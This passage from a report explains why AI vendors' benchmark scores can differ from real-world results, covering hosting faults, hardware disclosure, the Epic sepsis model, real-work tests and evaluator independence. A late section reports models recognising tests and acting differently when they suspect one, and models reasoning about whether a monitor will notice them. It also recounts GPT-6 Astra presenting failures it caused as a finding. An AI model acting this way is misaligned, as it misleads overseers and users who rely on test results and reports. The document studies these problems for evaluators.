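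For the support vendor, rounding mostly adds to the variation between runs and is about as likely to raise the 82% as to lower it. Repeated runs on busy servers already include this variation, but those at temperature zero on an otherwise idle machine may not, because the batch size never changes. If ten such runs all give 164 correct replies, the vendor could wrongly conclude that a buyer's machines would give 164 too.

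### The same model from different hosts

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so many companies host the same one and sell access to it. In December 2025, Epoch AI tested how much the choice of provider matters by running several popular open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Every model's score varied by provider, some more than others. Epoch also listed what had gone wrong.

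| Fault | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| The provider refuses requests because too many arrive at once | Questions go unanswered |
| The reply is empty or breaks off early | The final answer is missing |
| The limit on reply length is lower than advertised | Long reasoning stops before the answer |
| The reply takes more than ten minutes | The harness gives up |
| The model repeats a passage until it reaches the length limit | It never gives an answer |
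| The setting for reasoning effort does not reach the model | Low, medium and high effort all score the same |

Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes a score, but in this test it retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. The test therefore measured the providers' reliability as well as the quality of their answers. Some faults also came from the connection, such as when OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, failed to give Amazon's service the right setting for reasoning effort. OpenRouter paid for the requests that Epoch made through it, and Epoch says it kept full editorial control.

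Providers were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, then a recent model, than the more established Qwen3. Epoch says new models often come with bugs that providers fix later. Outside testers want to test a model as soon as it comes out, when such bugs are most common, so their first scores are likely to be too low and can make an accurate vendor figure look exaggerated.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, began checking the providers itself. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It focuses on tool calls, the structured messages a model outputs to make the harness do something, such as search the support vendor's help pages.

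One measure is whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. If both call a tool on B requests, only the provider's copy on P, and only Moonshot's on M, then

similarity = 2B / (2B + P + M)

A second measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format. The table gives some results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, which Moonshot tested that November.

| Provider or software | Similarity to Moonshot's service | Tool calls in a valid format |
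|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM (free software for running models) | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

A similarity of 80% is better than it looks, because Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% when compared with itself. The model doesn't always make the same choice, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The invalid tool calls are more serious. If a quarter of the support assistant's searches failed in this way and the harness did not retry them, the assistant would have to answer many tickets without the help pages.

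Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the providers it tests, and the test treats Moonshot's own service as the correct one. Moonshot has published the test program and half of the requests, so others can repeat much of the check. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) also cites an outside evaluation by Andon Labs that favoured Moonshot's service for tool calls.

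An independent attempt to repeat the results showed that the providers were only partly to blame. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the downloaded model on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main cause of the gap was a mismatch between vLLM and Moonshot's files, which led vLLM to leave out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. Without the marker, the model often continued the user's text. After Moonshot corrected its files, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007.

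Another 318 calls were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's own service prevents such calls with extra software called the Enforcer. A score from that service therefore reflects the model plus the Enforcer, but people who download the model do not get the Enforcer. Moonshot now advises providers to add similar software.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot traced many complaints about low benchmark scores to incorrect randomness settings, so the checks start with those settings, then cover images, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

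### Faults in a vendor's own service

Buying access directly from a model's developer doesn't rule out hosting faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and the faults affected these hardware platforms differently.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service, the share never exceeded 0.18%. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

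The other two faults began on 25 August. An incorrect setting on servers with Google's chips sometimes made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Claude's program used a shortcut to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes the compiled version could drop the most likely one. Anthropic had previously patched a related problem in which 16-bit and 32-bit calculations gave different results for which token was most likely. It removed the patch because it thought it had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed the compiler fault.

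Anthropic's own evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Small faults are hard to detect this way. If 0.8% of the support assistant's replies went wrong, one or two more tickets would fail in a test of 200, a change well within the test's standard error of 2.7 points. If every reply went wrong on a server that handled 16% of requests, the score would fall from 82% to 69%, but only while the fault lasted, so a test run a week before it began would not show it.

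Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Continuous testing would also be worthwhile for the support vendor, because buyers can learn from its 200 tickets only how its servers performed on the day of the test.

### Speed, cost and energy

An accuracy score is meant to measure the model, so the hardware is mostly a source of unwanted variation. Claims about speed, cost or energy describe the hardware as well as the model. "Replies in three seconds" means little unless the vendor reports which machine it used and the load on that machine.

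Suppose the support vendor rents a machine for $4 an hour. The machine can process tickets one at a time or 16 together, but each reply is slower when it processes 16 together.

| | One ticket at a time | 16 tickets together |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a reply | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Tickets per hour | 1,200 | 9,600 |
| Cost per ticket | 0.33 cents | 0.04 cents |
| Power | 700 watts | 1,000 watts |
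| Energy per ticket | 2,100 joules | 375 joules |

The energy per ticket is the power multiplied by the time, divided by the number of tickets in the batch. The vendor could advertise three-second replies at 0.04 cents each. Both figures are accurate, but no customer would get both at once. The costs also assume that tickets arrive continuously. If the machine is busy only a quarter of the time, each ticket costs four times as much.

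The best chip can also depend on the software. The software that Cooper and colleagues built for reproducible answers ran faster on Nvidia's L40S than on its H100 for most of the model's layers, although the H100 has more than twice the memory bandwidth and would be expected to generate text faster. This is because the software cannot use the part of the H100 that gives the chip its main advantage.

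Speed claims also go out of date quickly. In a 2025 round of tests with the model Llama 2 70B, the best result was 3.3 times as fast as a year earlier and the median speed had doubled, according to AIwire (2025). A vendor that compares its new system with a rival's year-old figure could therefore show a large lead just because the rival's figure is old.

### How MLPerf and SPEC police hardware claims

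That round was part of MLPerf, a family of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The companies test their own machines, as AI vendors do with their models, but must follow common rules. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* explains that these rules are needed because the systems on the market differ by five orders of magnitude in performance and three in power consumption.

MLPerf has two main divisions. In the closed division, every company must run the same model as the reference version, so that readers can compare the machines. In the open division, a company may use a different model or retrain the original, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* set no minimum accuracy for open results, so a company can get a faster result by running a less accurate model. Only closed results require extra runs to check compliance.

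In 2025 the chip maker AMD submitted a fast result, obtained with 4-bit numbers, to the open division. AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* says the result met all the rules of the closed division. That may well be true, but the open division doesn't require the compliance runs that would support the claim.

When companies discuss their MLPerf results, MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow them to compare a result only with compatible MLPerf results and require them to point out any difference in version, division, number of chips or verification status. A similar rule for AI models would have required OpenAI to say beside the ARC-AGI-3 scores, and not only in a footnote, that its two models had used different harnesses.

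MLCommons' rules require companies to submit a description of the system and the source code needed to repeat the result, and a committee to review the submissions. According to 2021 slides by David Kanter, companies run each of MLPerf's training speed tests several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest, so they can't publish a single lucky run. Energy figures need separate measurements, which not every result has. HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (2022) reported 5,300 performance results in one round but only 2,400 power measurements.

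In February 2024, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes tests of ordinary processors, ruled that an Intel compiler used advance knowledge of one SPEC test program and its data to make that program run faster. SPEC wants optimisations to apply widely, and it found that this one was narrow. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports that SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 results. The ruling concerned two versions of one program in a suite of 43 benchmarks.

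The machines had run the test program that fast, but it was wrong to conclude that they would run a buyer's programs equally well. The support vendor would make the same mistake if it stored ready-made replies to its 200 test tickets and advertised the average response time.

SPEC left the flagged results online with a warning attached. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* shows an example for a Dell server. SPEC could trace the affected results because every result lists the compiler and its version. Vendors rarely name the software they use to run AI models, so if a similar fault were found in that software, nobody outside the companies could tell which published scores it had affected.

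### What a hardware disclosure must contain

A SPEC result is a good model for AI vendors. One from SPEC (2025) lists the processor, memory, storage, operating system, compiler and firmware, with version numbers. It also says that the power settings favoured performance at the cost of extra electricity. For an AI system, the list has to cover the host and the limits on each task as well. The support vendor's disclosure might look like this:

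| Item | Example for the 82% claim |
|---|---|
| Chips | Two Nvidia H100s |
| Number format | BF16 for both storage and calculation |
| Software for running the model | vLLM, with the exact version and any changes |
| Host and dates | The vendor's own servers, 3 and 4 March, the same servers that customers use |
| Load | Up to 16 tickets at a time |
| Memory for the harness | 4 GB guaranteed, shut down at 12 GB |
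| Limits on each reply | 30 seconds and 4,000 tokens |
| Failed requests | Retried once, then counted as wrong; three of 200 tickets affected |
| Speed, cost and energy | All measured in the same run, with the median and the slowest 5% of replies |

Some vendors can't name one type of chip because their systems spread requests over several, but they can still list the types and say whether the test used the public service or reserved machines. A vendor may also fairly leave out the exact number of chips to keep details of its servers from competitors. That reason doesn't justify leaving out the time limit or the number of failed requests, which reveal almost nothing about the servers. With those two figures, a buyer who measures a lower score than the vendor reported can check whether the difference came from wrong answers or late ones.

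## From test conditions to everyday use

A buyer could run the support assistant on the vendor's machines, with the same harness and settings, and still get correct replies less than 82% of the time. The buyer's customers send different tickets from the ones the vendor's staff wrote, may misread the replies, and ask about different things over time.

### The mix of cases

Suppose 160 of the 200 test tickets were easy, such as a question about opening hours, and 40 were hard, such as a refund for an order that arrived in two parcels. The assistant got 144 of the easy tickets right (90%) and 20 of the hard ones (50%), for a total of 164 (82%). If half of a buyer's tickets are hard, the same assistant will get only 70% right.

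In general, if a share wᵢ of the tickets is of type i, and the assistant gets a share aᵢ of that type right, then

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

An assistant that is accurate on 90% of easy tickets and 50% of hard ones scores 82% on a test where 20% of tickets are hard (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82). Its accuracy falls to 70% for a buyer whose tickets are half easy and half hard (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70). With two types of ticket, the loss is the increase in the share of hard tickets multiplied by the gap in accuracy, here 0.30 × 40 points, or 12 points. The mix would make no difference if the assistant handled both types equally well.

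The mix of easy and hard tickets can also change which of two products is better, for example when a competitor's assistant is worse on easy tickets but much better on hard ones.

| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | Vendor's test (20% hard) | Buyer's tickets (50% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's assistant | 90% | 50% | 82% | 70% |
| The competitor's assistant | 80% | 75% | 79% | 77.5% |

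Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. The software engineering scores are a better guide for a company that wants help with programming.

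The formula assumes that the assistant is as accurate on each type of ticket in everyday use as it was in the test. If the buyer's hard tickets are harder than the vendor's, and the assistant gets only 40% of them right, its overall accuracy will be 65%. The test must also include every type of ticket the buyer receives. If a tenth of the buyer's tickets are in a language that the test left out, and the assistant would get 70% of the rest right, its overall accuracy could be from 63% to 73%.

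A test with few hard tickets also measures accuracy on them imprecisely. The 50% figure comes from only 40 tickets, so its standard error is about eight percentage points. The buyer's estimate of 70% therefore has a 95% interval of about 62% to 78%, even if every assumption holds. Buyers could do this calculation themselves if vendors published results by ticket type, with the number of tickets in each.

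### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case of a vendor's reported results not holding up in everyday use comes from medicine. Epic, a US medical records software company, built a model to warn hospital staff about sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment reduces deaths. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

The first version was a regression formula that calculated a risk score from a patient's record, using the same weights at every hospital. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

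*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The study used only the scores from before sepsis began, since a later warning is of little use, and found an AUC of 0.63.

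They then counted what would happen if staff got an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it flagged. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff who get that many false alarms tend to start ignoring alerts.

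The share of alerts that are right depends on how common sepsis is, even if the model works equally well everywhere. At a hospital with twice as much sepsis, a model that caught the same share of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged the same share of other patients would be right in about 23% of its alerts, rather than 12%. Figures like the 12% therefore need to be interpreted as carefully as the 82%.

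Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. This is a fair objection to the counts in the table, because a hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer alerts or lower it to miss fewer cases. But the AUC covers all thresholds, so changing the threshold would have left it at 0.63. Only a change to the scores, such as new weights fitted to the hospital's own patients, could have raised it.

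Michigan's result fell within a wide range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Epic's figures may therefore have been correct for the hospitals it had studied, but it was a mistake to expect them at every other hospital.

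Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data to predict sepsis under a widely used medical definition. Local training addresses the problem Epic had raised in its reply. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* then tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays at four major US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

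That is probably a real improvement, but the new figures aren't directly comparable with Michigan's 0.63. Studies differ in how they define sepsis and in whether they evaluate the model once per patient or once per prediction. A model that updated its score every 15 minutes would give a patient 672 scores in a week. If a study uses each patient's highest score, patients without sepsis who stay longer have more chances of a high one. If it evaluates every prediction, the patients who stay longest get the most weight. Either choice can change the AUC even if the model stays the same.

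Like the first version, the second produced a great many alerts, most of them false. Its results also varied widely between the four health systems. The study advises hospitals to silence some alerts and to validate the model locally, even after local training.

Epic's model is not unusual. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms for reading medical images, each tested both on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. Of the 86, 81% were less accurate on the data from elsewhere, 49% by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 24% by at least 0.10.

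Some drops are likely even if an algorithm works equally well everywhere. Chance alone would make about half of the outside results lower, and developers who pick their best version on the first data set will usually see a slightly lower score on the next. Chance and selection are less likely to explain drops of 0.10. The review could include only algorithms that somebody had tested elsewhere, and nobody knows whether the others would do better or worse.

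### Benchmark scores and real work

A hospital can at least compare the model's alerts with what later happened to its patients. Claims about general-purpose AI models are often as broad as "it can do office work", so researchers have to decide which work to test.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch AI says each model got about as much context as a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI then scored the results against a list of requirements it would set for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

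Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which a manager who read only the summary could easily have believed.

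Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the contractor level in analysing a data centre.

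Fable therefore met about 82% of the requirements on average, but it finished none of the tasks to the employee standard. The support vendor's 82% is instead the share of tickets that the assistant finished correctly. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance for each, it does so about 1% of the time.

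The 17-point gap is good evidence that two models with equal benchmark scores can differ at work, but its size is uncertain. The first round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average difference would have a standard error of 7.5 points. Epoch, one small research organisation, also chose the tasks and set the standard. Its results are weak evidence of which model would be better at bookkeeping, for example.

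One likely cause of the gap is that benchmark designers prefer tasks with exact instructions, because a program can grade them. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. Fable 5.1 designed a graphic too crowded to read easily, even with many examples of Epoch's style. In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a vendor that used the same models as graders might have missed these weaknesses.

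Exact instructions help a model because they let it check its own progress. On Epoch AI's podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The best models could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. The models could run the original program any number of times and compare the outputs, but few employers can provide a finished copy of the work they want done.

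### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Each project comes with the client's instructions, the necessary files and the work a human professional delivered. An agent gets the same instructions and files, and people compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good. Its score is the share of projects it passes.

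In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Much of the agents' work was below a professional standard, and some was incomplete. Many of the same models already scored very well on question-and-answer benchmarks, so the index was strong evidence that those scores did not carry over to paid projects.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 95% confidence interval for Fable's score is about 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain either the rise since 2025 or Fable's lead. But this is a vendor's figure for its own model, and part of the lead could come from the harness, the effort setting or the grading.

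A score of 41.3% doesn't mean AI can do 41% of remote work. The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team. It also counts a small project as much as a large one. If an agent passed the two cheapest of five projects worth $100, $100, $200, $600 and $2,000, it would score 40% but earn less than 7% of the money.

Other tests of paid work leave out even more. The freelance marketplace Upwork tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that Upwork chose only fixed-price jobs with one delivery and a clear scope, and excluded open-ended and complex work. This removed the kind of work on which the models Epoch tested did worst.

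Selection can also make a test too hard. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are those models can't yet do, so the average understates how much of Epoch's work AI can handle. A support manager who sent all the easy tickets to an AI assistant and then tested it only on the rest would underestimate it in the same way.

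Tests built from real work include the messy files and vague instructions that most benchmarks leave out, so a system's accuracy on each type of task is closer to what a buyer would see. However, these tests can't reproduce the mix of task types in a buyer's own work, so overall accuracy may still differ.

The most useful test for a buyer is probably one that uses its own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends choosing tasks that people at a workplace do regularly and retesting AI on them as it improves. A support company could do this with a random sample of last month's tickets, which would already have the right mix of ticket types.

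### What people do with the answers

Staff who write test tickets know what information the assistant needs and tend to include it. A customer may forget the order number, describe the wrong problem or stop reading after the first sentence of the reply. Even a random sample of real tickets doesn't show how people respond to the assistant.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) measured how much results can differ between test conditions and everyday use. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and where to seek help. Some people could use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant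 condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

The failure came partly from the participants, who often left out important symptoms, and partly from the models, which often mentioned the right condition among several others. Participants then chose badly from these. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were imagining an illness, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully. But a difference of 60 points is much larger than most of the effects of hardware or grading, and a test that gives the model all the facts in one message can't detect it.

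Many support companies have an employee check the assistant's replies before they go out. If the assistant gets a share a of the replies right, and the employee catches and corrects a share c of the wrong ones, then

final accuracy = a + (1 − a)c

Suppose an employee checks an AI assistant's replies before they reach customers and never spoils a correct one. If the assistant is 82% accurate and the employee corrects half of its errors, customers get 91% correct replies. But people check less carefully when they trust a system. Suppose the company buys a better assistant with 90% accuracy, and the employee, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only a tenth of them. Customers still get 91% correct replies, despite the eight-point improvement in the assistant's accuracy.

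Customers can also trust the assistant too much. A customer who gets a confident but wrong answer about a refund may accept it and never write again. If the company counts a ticket as solved when the customer stops writing, this makes the assistant look better than it is. Epic's model had the opposite problem, since staff who see frequent false alarms learn to distrust the correct ones too.

### Changes after the test

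A test describes one system at one time, and both the system and its surroundings can change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports how often the Epic model issued alerts in the weeks around the first COVID-19 cases. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

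The number of alerts rose even though nobody had changed the model. Hospitals were postponing planned operations, which left sicker patients in the wards, and COVID-19 can produce many of the same signs as sepsis. The study counted alerts without checking how many were correct, so some of the increase may have been justified. But a hospital that had planned its staffing around the earlier number now had more than twice as many alerts per patient.

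The support assistant could also lose accuracy less dramatically. Suppose 10% of a buyer's tickets ask about the deadline for returns, and the assistant gets 90% of those right. The company then shortens the deadline from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the help pages that the assistant searches. All of its answers about the deadline are now wrong, and its overall accuracy falls by nine points, from 82% to 73%. If the vendor repeats its test with the old answer sheet, the score will still be 82%, because the answer sheet and the help pages both give the old deadline.

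A model update can make a test result outdated even when customers' questions stay the same. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, two weeks after Hong and colleagues published their results for 5.1. New versions are usually better on average but can be worse at particular tasks, and a vendor that builds its product on another company's model may have little control over when that model changes. Scores can also change while the model stays the same. Epoch recalculates its index as it adds results, and between Lee's comparison and late October, Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166. A buyer should therefore compare only scores from the same date.

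### Models that recognise a test

Some recent models recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They may then respond differently to a test question than to an identical question from a customer. This matters most for tests of a model's conduct, such as whether it is honest or stays within its instructions, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would pass them.

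OpenAI has published passages of written reasoning in which models consider whether a hidden test will run after they hand in their work, or whether a monitor will notice what they are doing. These passages show that a model can take a possible test into account, but not how often it does so without writing it down, or how much its behaviour changes.

In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to measure how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, the model had said it suspected one. The researchers then weakened the patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognising artificial situations, and bad behaviour became more frequent in some of these experiments. This is better evidence than reading the model's reasoning, because the researchers changed something and observed the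 effect. But weakening these patterns may also disturb other abilities, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognises tests. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI before its release in July 2026, found that the model said it was being tested in 16% of samples. An earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5 did so in 43%, according to the news site Forkast. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this drop could be good news, if the newer model recognises fewer tests, or bad news, if it recognises just as many but mentions it less often. For example, if both models recognised half of the tests, the older one would have mentioned it in 86% of those cases and the newer one in 32%.

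The case-mix formula can show how recognising tests affects a model's score if "recognised as a test" is treated as one type of case. Suppose a model recognises 40% of the tasks in a safety test as tests, and behaves properly in 99% of those and 90% of the rest. Its score is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.90, or 93.6%. In everyday use there are no tests to recognise, so the true figure is 90%. The rate of bad behaviour is then 10%, more than one and a half times the 6.4% measured in the test.

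Models have more trouble telling a test from real use when its tasks come from real use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. Astra got roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI still lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment results. The simulation also covers only the work of OpenAI's employees, whose requests may be quite unlike those of customers, and it can count only behaviour the monitoring system flagged.

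Evaluation awareness is less of a threat to the support vendor's results, since the assistant is unlikely to get refund deadlines right only in tests. But the vendor might also claim that the assistant never promises refunds it can't give. Tickets with perfect spelling, invented names and the order number 12345 would test that claim poorly, so it would be better to use old tickets from real customers, with the personal details replaced by realistic ones.

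## Who runs the evaluation and how independent they are

A buyer who doubts the 82% could ask for someone other than the vendor to repeat the test. Vendors seldom offer this. Only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included an outside evaluation. But suppose the support vendor pays a firm $20,000 to test its assistant. The firm uses the vendor's 200 tickets, runs the test on the vendor's servers and needs the vendor's permission to publish. Even if the firm's staff are honest, the vendor still controls most of the things that could make the score too high.

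### The parts of independence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and findings, publish without undue influence from the vendor or whoever supplies their computing, repeat their tests, and keep testing over the years. The paper separates control over a test's design from control over the computing, data, money and model access the test needs, since an evaluator can control the design without controlling these resources.

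A buyer can judge an evaluator's independence by who pays, who picks the tests, what access the evaluator gets, who decides on publication and who can end the relationship. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of evaluator, though contracts vary.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who picks the tests | Access to the system | Who decides on publication | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
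| Vendor's own staff | Vendor | Vendor | Complete | Vendor | Vendor |
| Paid contractor | Usually the vendor | Vendor or contractor | What the contract allows | Often the vendor | Vendor |
| Benchmark owner | Owner or sponsors | Owner | Usually the public service | Owner | Owner; the vendor could close its account |
| Non-profit evaluator | Mostly donors | Evaluator | Public service or early access | Evaluator, sometimes after the vendor's review | Donors; the vendor can refuse early access |
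| Government institute | Taxpayers | Institute | Often early access, sometimes without safeguards | Institute, within its agreements | Government; the vendor too if cooperation is voluntary |

OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra are an example of testing by a vendor's own staff. OpenAI ran the models and chose the settings. It could also revise the page reporting the figures at any time, and it did revise it.

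Scale AI, a commercial evaluator, became the first outside firm to test models for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Under the agreement, the government could create benchmarks while Scale did the testing, so the vendor would not pick the tasks. But vendors could choose whether to share their results with the institute. If most of them shared only good results, the institute would get too favourable a picture, even if the tests were flawless. A vendor that hired five honest firms and published only the highest score would also give too favourable a picture.

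Iterate.ai owns the benchmark for business AI systems described in *IBIB* (2026). It ranked 11 systems, none of which was its own or contained any of its components. It paid the full $245.99 to run them and took no credits or discounts from the vendors. None of the vendors could influence the results. However, Iterate.ai also sells business AI systems, and several of the 11 come from its competitors. The vendors had no chance to reply before publication, so they could not point out mistakes in the set-up. Iterate.ai disclosed both problems, so readers can take them into account.

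METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, chooses its own tasks but depends on vendors for early access. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Epoch AI similarly needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying for FrontierMath.

Governments can fund tests themselves, but they may still need vendors' cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute tested versions of OpenAI's models with cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't get, on this network. AISI's website describes its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, which suggests that either company could stop cooperating.

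An evaluator that needs early access to a vendor's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research on this pressure, which can affect findings even if nobody at the vendor asks for a change. They also examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. That result follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires evaluators to be able to keep testing. The practical concern still holds, because a provider that lends an evaluator free computing can withdraw it, and results are hard to check if nobody can repeat the test.

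### Why more evaluators may not help

Averaging the scores of several evaluators helps a buyer less if the evaluators make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of m evaluators has a typical error of s points, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Adding up variances and covariances, as for several tickets from one customer, and dividing by m² gives

variance of the average = (ms² + m(m − 1)rs²) / m² = s²(r + (1 − r)/m)

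The typical error of the average is the square root of this value. The results below assume that each evaluator is typically off by five points.

| Number of evaluators | Error if r = 0 | Error if r = 0.3 | Error if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
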